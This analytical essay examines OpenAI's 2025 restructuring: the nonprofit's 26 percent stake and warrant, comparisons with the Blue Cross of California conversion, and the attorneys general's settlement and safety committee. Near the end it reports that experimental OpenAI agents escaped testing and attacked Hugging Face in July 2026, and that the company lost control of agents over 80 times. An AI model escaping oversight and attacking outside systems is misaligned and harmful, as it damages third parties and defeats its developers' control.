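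The better objection is that Musk was bidding for control, and a charity that keeps control doesn't need to match an offer for it. This objection was weak in February, because OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI was in effect refusing to sell Musk the control it proposed to give its own investors. The objection became much stronger in May, when OpenAI dropped that plan.

### The 26 percent stake

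In September 2025 OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. When the deal closed in October, he put the stake, 26 percent of the company, at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft got 27 percent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

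The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was valued at $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) implies the same total, since Microsoft's $135 billion is a 27 percent stake. Both figures assume the same price for the company, so the match is no evidence that the nonprofit should have received 26 percent rather than 15 or 50.

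The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares under set conditions. OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, said the Foundation would get "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. If the total number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. The description did not say how many shares the Foundation would get.

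In December 2026 The New York Times reported from a tax filing that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) splits this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), calls warrants. On these figures, the equity gained roughly 8 percent between October and the end of 2025, and most of the apparent increase from $130 billion to $167 billion comes from counting the warrant.

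A right to receive shares in some circumstances cannot be worth more than the shares themselves. If $140.2 billion was still about 26 percent of the company, $26.8 billion was about 5 percent, so the warrant must cover at least about 5 percent. It probably covers more, given how far the share price has to rise. This assumes that the filing valued the warrant sensibly.

### Was 26 percent enough?

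Thezvi argues that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and got far too little in return. Whether that is right depends largely on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table compares the nonprofit's old claim with its 26 percent stake. It uses the law professors' assumption of $1 trillion in caps and ignores the warrant, later share issues and the small portion of earlier profits due to the nonprofit.

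| Total profits paid out | Old claim | 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI becomes a very successful company but loses heavily if it becomes something much larger, though the warrant returns part of that loss. The loss is awkward for OpenAI because it had justified the caps by the possibility that advanced AI would produce wealth on that scale. Lower caps would help the critics, since with $200 billion in caps the old claim would be worth more than the new stake once total profits passed $270 billion.

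OpenAI's defenders can reply that the old terms were driving investors away, and that a large claim on a company short of money might be worth less than 26 percent of a well-funded one. There is some evidence for this, since SoftBank had made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring. But that condition also gave the nonprofit a strong bargaining position, because nobody could complete the deal without it.

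Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have published an independent appraisal of the exchange, so outsiders cannot check how likely its negotiators considered very large profits. Secrecy was common in the hospital deals too, and most of the parties GAO approached refused to hand over their valuations. Consumers Union had urged regulators to make every estimate public.

The value of control could change the answer more than any of this. At the bankers' 20 to 40 percent, control of a $500 billion company would be worth $100 billion to $200 billion. If the Foundation really kept control, its $130 billion in stock paid only for its claim on profits. If it kept control only on paper, the stock also had to pay for the lost control, leaving at most $30 billion for the profit claim.

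## Who receives the assets: independent foundations or continued control

After Blue Cross of California offered all its assets to charity in September 1994, Mendoza still had to settle who would control them. If the insurer's own directors ran the new foundation, they could use its money to help the company. Some of OpenAI's critics had the same worry in 2025. Others worried more that a foundation entirely separate from OpenAI would have no say in how the company develops AI.

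### How California separated the money from the company

Blue Cross first proposed a single foundation run by the old Blue Cross board. It would have been a 501(c)(4) organization, a tax category that, according to The American Prospect, political groups such as the National Rifle Association typically use. The foundation could have donated to election campaigns and sponsored ballot initiatives. Its conflict-of-interest rules would also have been looser than an ordinary charitable foundation's, so it could have funded research that helped Blue Cross's business. Consumer groups rejected the plan.

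During this dispute, the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association issued rules that protected a plan's managers from being replaced. The rules also sought to give the plan's old directors a supermajority on the new foundation's board and control over any sale of its stock. A plan that disobeyed could lose the right to use the Blue Cross name. Mendoza criticized the rules but won no significant changes. A foundation could therefore own most of an insurer and still be unable to replace its managers.

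The compromise created two foundations. The California Endowment was a 501(c)(3) organization, the usual category for charities, and new, independent directors held a majority on its board. Three search firms managed the selection under Mendoza's supervision. The California HealthCare Foundation was a 501(c)(4), and former Blue Cross directors held the majority. In exchange, its charter barred it from politics and lobbying and bound it to the stricter conflict-of-interest rules for 501(c)(3) foundations. It could not change those terms without the attorney general's approval. Together the foundations were to make at least $150 million in grants in 1996 and then pay out at least 5 percent of their combined assets every year.

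The HealthCare Foundation started with the stock and the Endowment with $800 million in cash. The Endowment was eventually to have more than $2 billion, so much of its money must have been due to come from the HealthCare Foundation, presumably as the latter sold its shares. Former Blue Cross directors would hold the stock for a time, but most of the wealth would end up with the Endowment's independent board. The American Prospect article still considered this imperfect and recommended that every conversion foundation be a 501(c)(3) with an entirely new board.

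Regulators had much less influence once the foundations had their money. In a 2000 article for Grantmakers In Health, Gary Yates and Thomas David, who ran the California Wellness Foundation, supported close public scrutiny before a conversion but argued that afterward the trustees should run the foundation like any other. They pointed out that California law made no distinction between charities created by conversions and other charities. Some legislators had taken a different view in the mid-1990s, when the State Assembly passed a bill to put the assets of all health conversion foundations into one large public foundation. The bill died in the Senate.

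### Does an endowment replace a mission?

The California Endowment makes grants and does not insure anyone. Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how much Blue Cross plans changed their behavior once they had shareholders. Mark Hall and Christopher Conover studied Blue Cross conversions and found little harm to the accessibility or affordability of insurance.

One possible explanation is that nonprofit status did little for the public. The American Prospect cites a GAO estimate that about 57 percent of nonprofit hospitals in three states spent less on care for the poor than they would have owed in taxes. The article's figures on health plans, however, favor nonprofits. In 1995 nine of the ten California HMOs that spent the largest share of their revenue on medical care were nonprofits. Kaiser, the largest of them, spent 96.8 percent, while the for-profit Blue Cross plan spent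 73 percent. But Kaiser ran its own medical practices, which makes the two hard to compare, and the figures do not show what Blue Cross spent before it had shareholders.

On this evidence, an endowment was an acceptable substitute for a nonprofit insurer, since a foundation with billions of dollars can pay for clinics and health programs whoever owns the insurer. Nonprofit hospitals were harder to replace, because a town may have only one. Yates and David supported the California attorney general's efforts to have money set aside for charity care near a converted hospital, on top of what the new foundation received.

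It is much less clear what a foundation could buy to replace a nonprofit that controls a leading AI developer.

### Independence or control

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April 2025 petition, wanted fully independent charities to receive OpenAI's charitable assets. That would have dealt with conflicts of interest by moving the assets out of OpenAI and putting people independent of the company in charge of them.

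The same month, a second group sent the two attorneys general an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton. The letter argues that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. It argues that control of a leading developer is worth more to a charity with that purpose than any sale price, because no amount of money could now buy the same influence elsewhere. It compares OpenAI's plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

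This argument applies the rule from Holt to OpenAI, since grants for health and education may be good for the public but are not what the charity was for. The signatories also raised a problem with enforcement. In an ordinary PBC, unlike a charity, only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the public benefit, and shareholders usually have a financial reason to favor that neglect.

I see no reason why a charity could not have both independence and control. Directors with no position or financial interest in the company could still appoint its board. Not for Private Gain asked for a similar arrangement, in which most of the nonprofit's board members had no interest in the for-profit arm and the board had enough staff and money to oversee it.

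OpenAI argued in its May 2025 letter that the charity should keep control and also hold shares. Ordinary shares would give the charity money sooner than its old claim on distant profits, and its resources would grow with the business. OpenAI also argued that if its structure kept driving investors away and the company fell behind, companies with no charitable duties would develop AGI instead. That argument has some force, since controlling a company that no longer matters would do little for the mission.

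But the shares also give the charity a reason not to use its control. A foundation with $130 billion in one company loses money when it delays that company's products. The warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, adds to this pressure. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which some signatories of the Not for Private Gain letter wrote after the deal closed, warns that the warrant could make the nonprofit favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The Blue Cross foundations also held stock, but nobody relied on them to decide whether the insurer's products were safe.

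### The October 2025 settlement

Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day, on largely the same terms. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

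Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create most other stock that votes for directors. The Blue Cross foundations had no comparable powers.

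The Foundation's control has two gaps. Its board may choose to give up the Class N stock, and other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent cannot block such a vote on its own, but the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to win it. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. The threat from removal looks limited for now, but it would grow if the Foundation's stake shrank.

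OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

This is the strongest part of the settlement and the best answer to the argument that money cannot replace control. But the rule is narrower than it may appear. For example, it does not expressly cover lobbying, where the company's interests could also conflict with its mission. The committee's exact powers depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not for Private Gain reviewed the deal. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the MOU does not guarantee them their own staff, although the company must give the Foundation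 reasonable support free of charge.

When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. As chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter may observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors matters much less when the Foundation's directors appoint themselves to the company's board. They owe different duties in each role, and the MOU addresses this mainly through annual training by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Mendoza, by contrast, had used search firms to bring in new people.

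The Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it and would have to go to court to stop it. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

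California's list does not include changes to the Foundation's own purpose, which the MOU preserves only "as of the Recapitalization". The omission is odd because the Foundation had already rewritten its purpose in 2020.

| | Blue Cross foundations | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company | Could not replace its managers | Appoints and can remove its directors |
| Directors | Independent majority at the Endowment, former Blue Cross majority at the HealthCare Foundation | All but one also on the company's board at closing |
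| Conflicts of interest | 501(c)(3) rules for both foundations | Mission-only rule on safety, annual training |
| Minimum grants | 5 percent of combined assets a year | None in the MOU |
| Later changes | HealthCare Foundation needed the attorney general's approval to change its safeguards | 21 days' notice of listed changes |

OpenAI's settlement provides for more continuing supervision than Yates and David thought proper for a conversion foundation. Senior company officials must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI cannot terminate the MOU without the attorney general's consent.

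The Not for Private Gain statement called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The outcome was worse than OpenAI's earlier structure, in which the nonprofit directly controlled the company's management and OpenAI reserved AGI technology for the nonprofit to govern.

### What the attorneys general did next

By October 2026, according to critics, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two were just enough to meet the MOU's minimum of two directors who serve only the Foundation.

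By then, OpenAI's safety controls had faced a serious test. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint.

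Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served one (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Under the MOU, Bonta's office was supposed to receive "timely information" at its regular meetings with OpenAI. In his complaint, Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings were a poor substitute for the power to compel documents.

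Bonta sued in November, naming both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A year earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said that the concessions he had obtained would ensure "safety will be prioritized". But the complaint's caption cites only California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable purpose. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he is seeking an injunction, the surrender of gains, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Any penalty on the Foundation would presumably come out of charitable money.

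It makes sense to sue this way because Bonta does not need to prove that the Foundation's directors breached their duties, and he can still ask a court to make OpenAI's testing safer. But it leaves the settlement's main safeguard, the safety committee, untested. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so in a charity-law case Bonta could have asked what its members knew about the testing and why they did not stop it. He reserved his rights in the MOU and could still bring such a case.

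Private enforcement is harder. In April 2025, Bonta's office refused to grant Musk relator status, which would have let him sue in California's name. Musk was also suing OpenAI in his own right, partly over whether his early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. After the restructuring closed, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In April 2026, weeks before trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behavior, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

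The refusal of relator status shows how much depends on the attorneys general. An outsider who wants to sue on the public's behalf needs permission from the official who may have approved the deal. Holt allowed a charity's dissenting trustees to sue without the attorney general's support, but most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.
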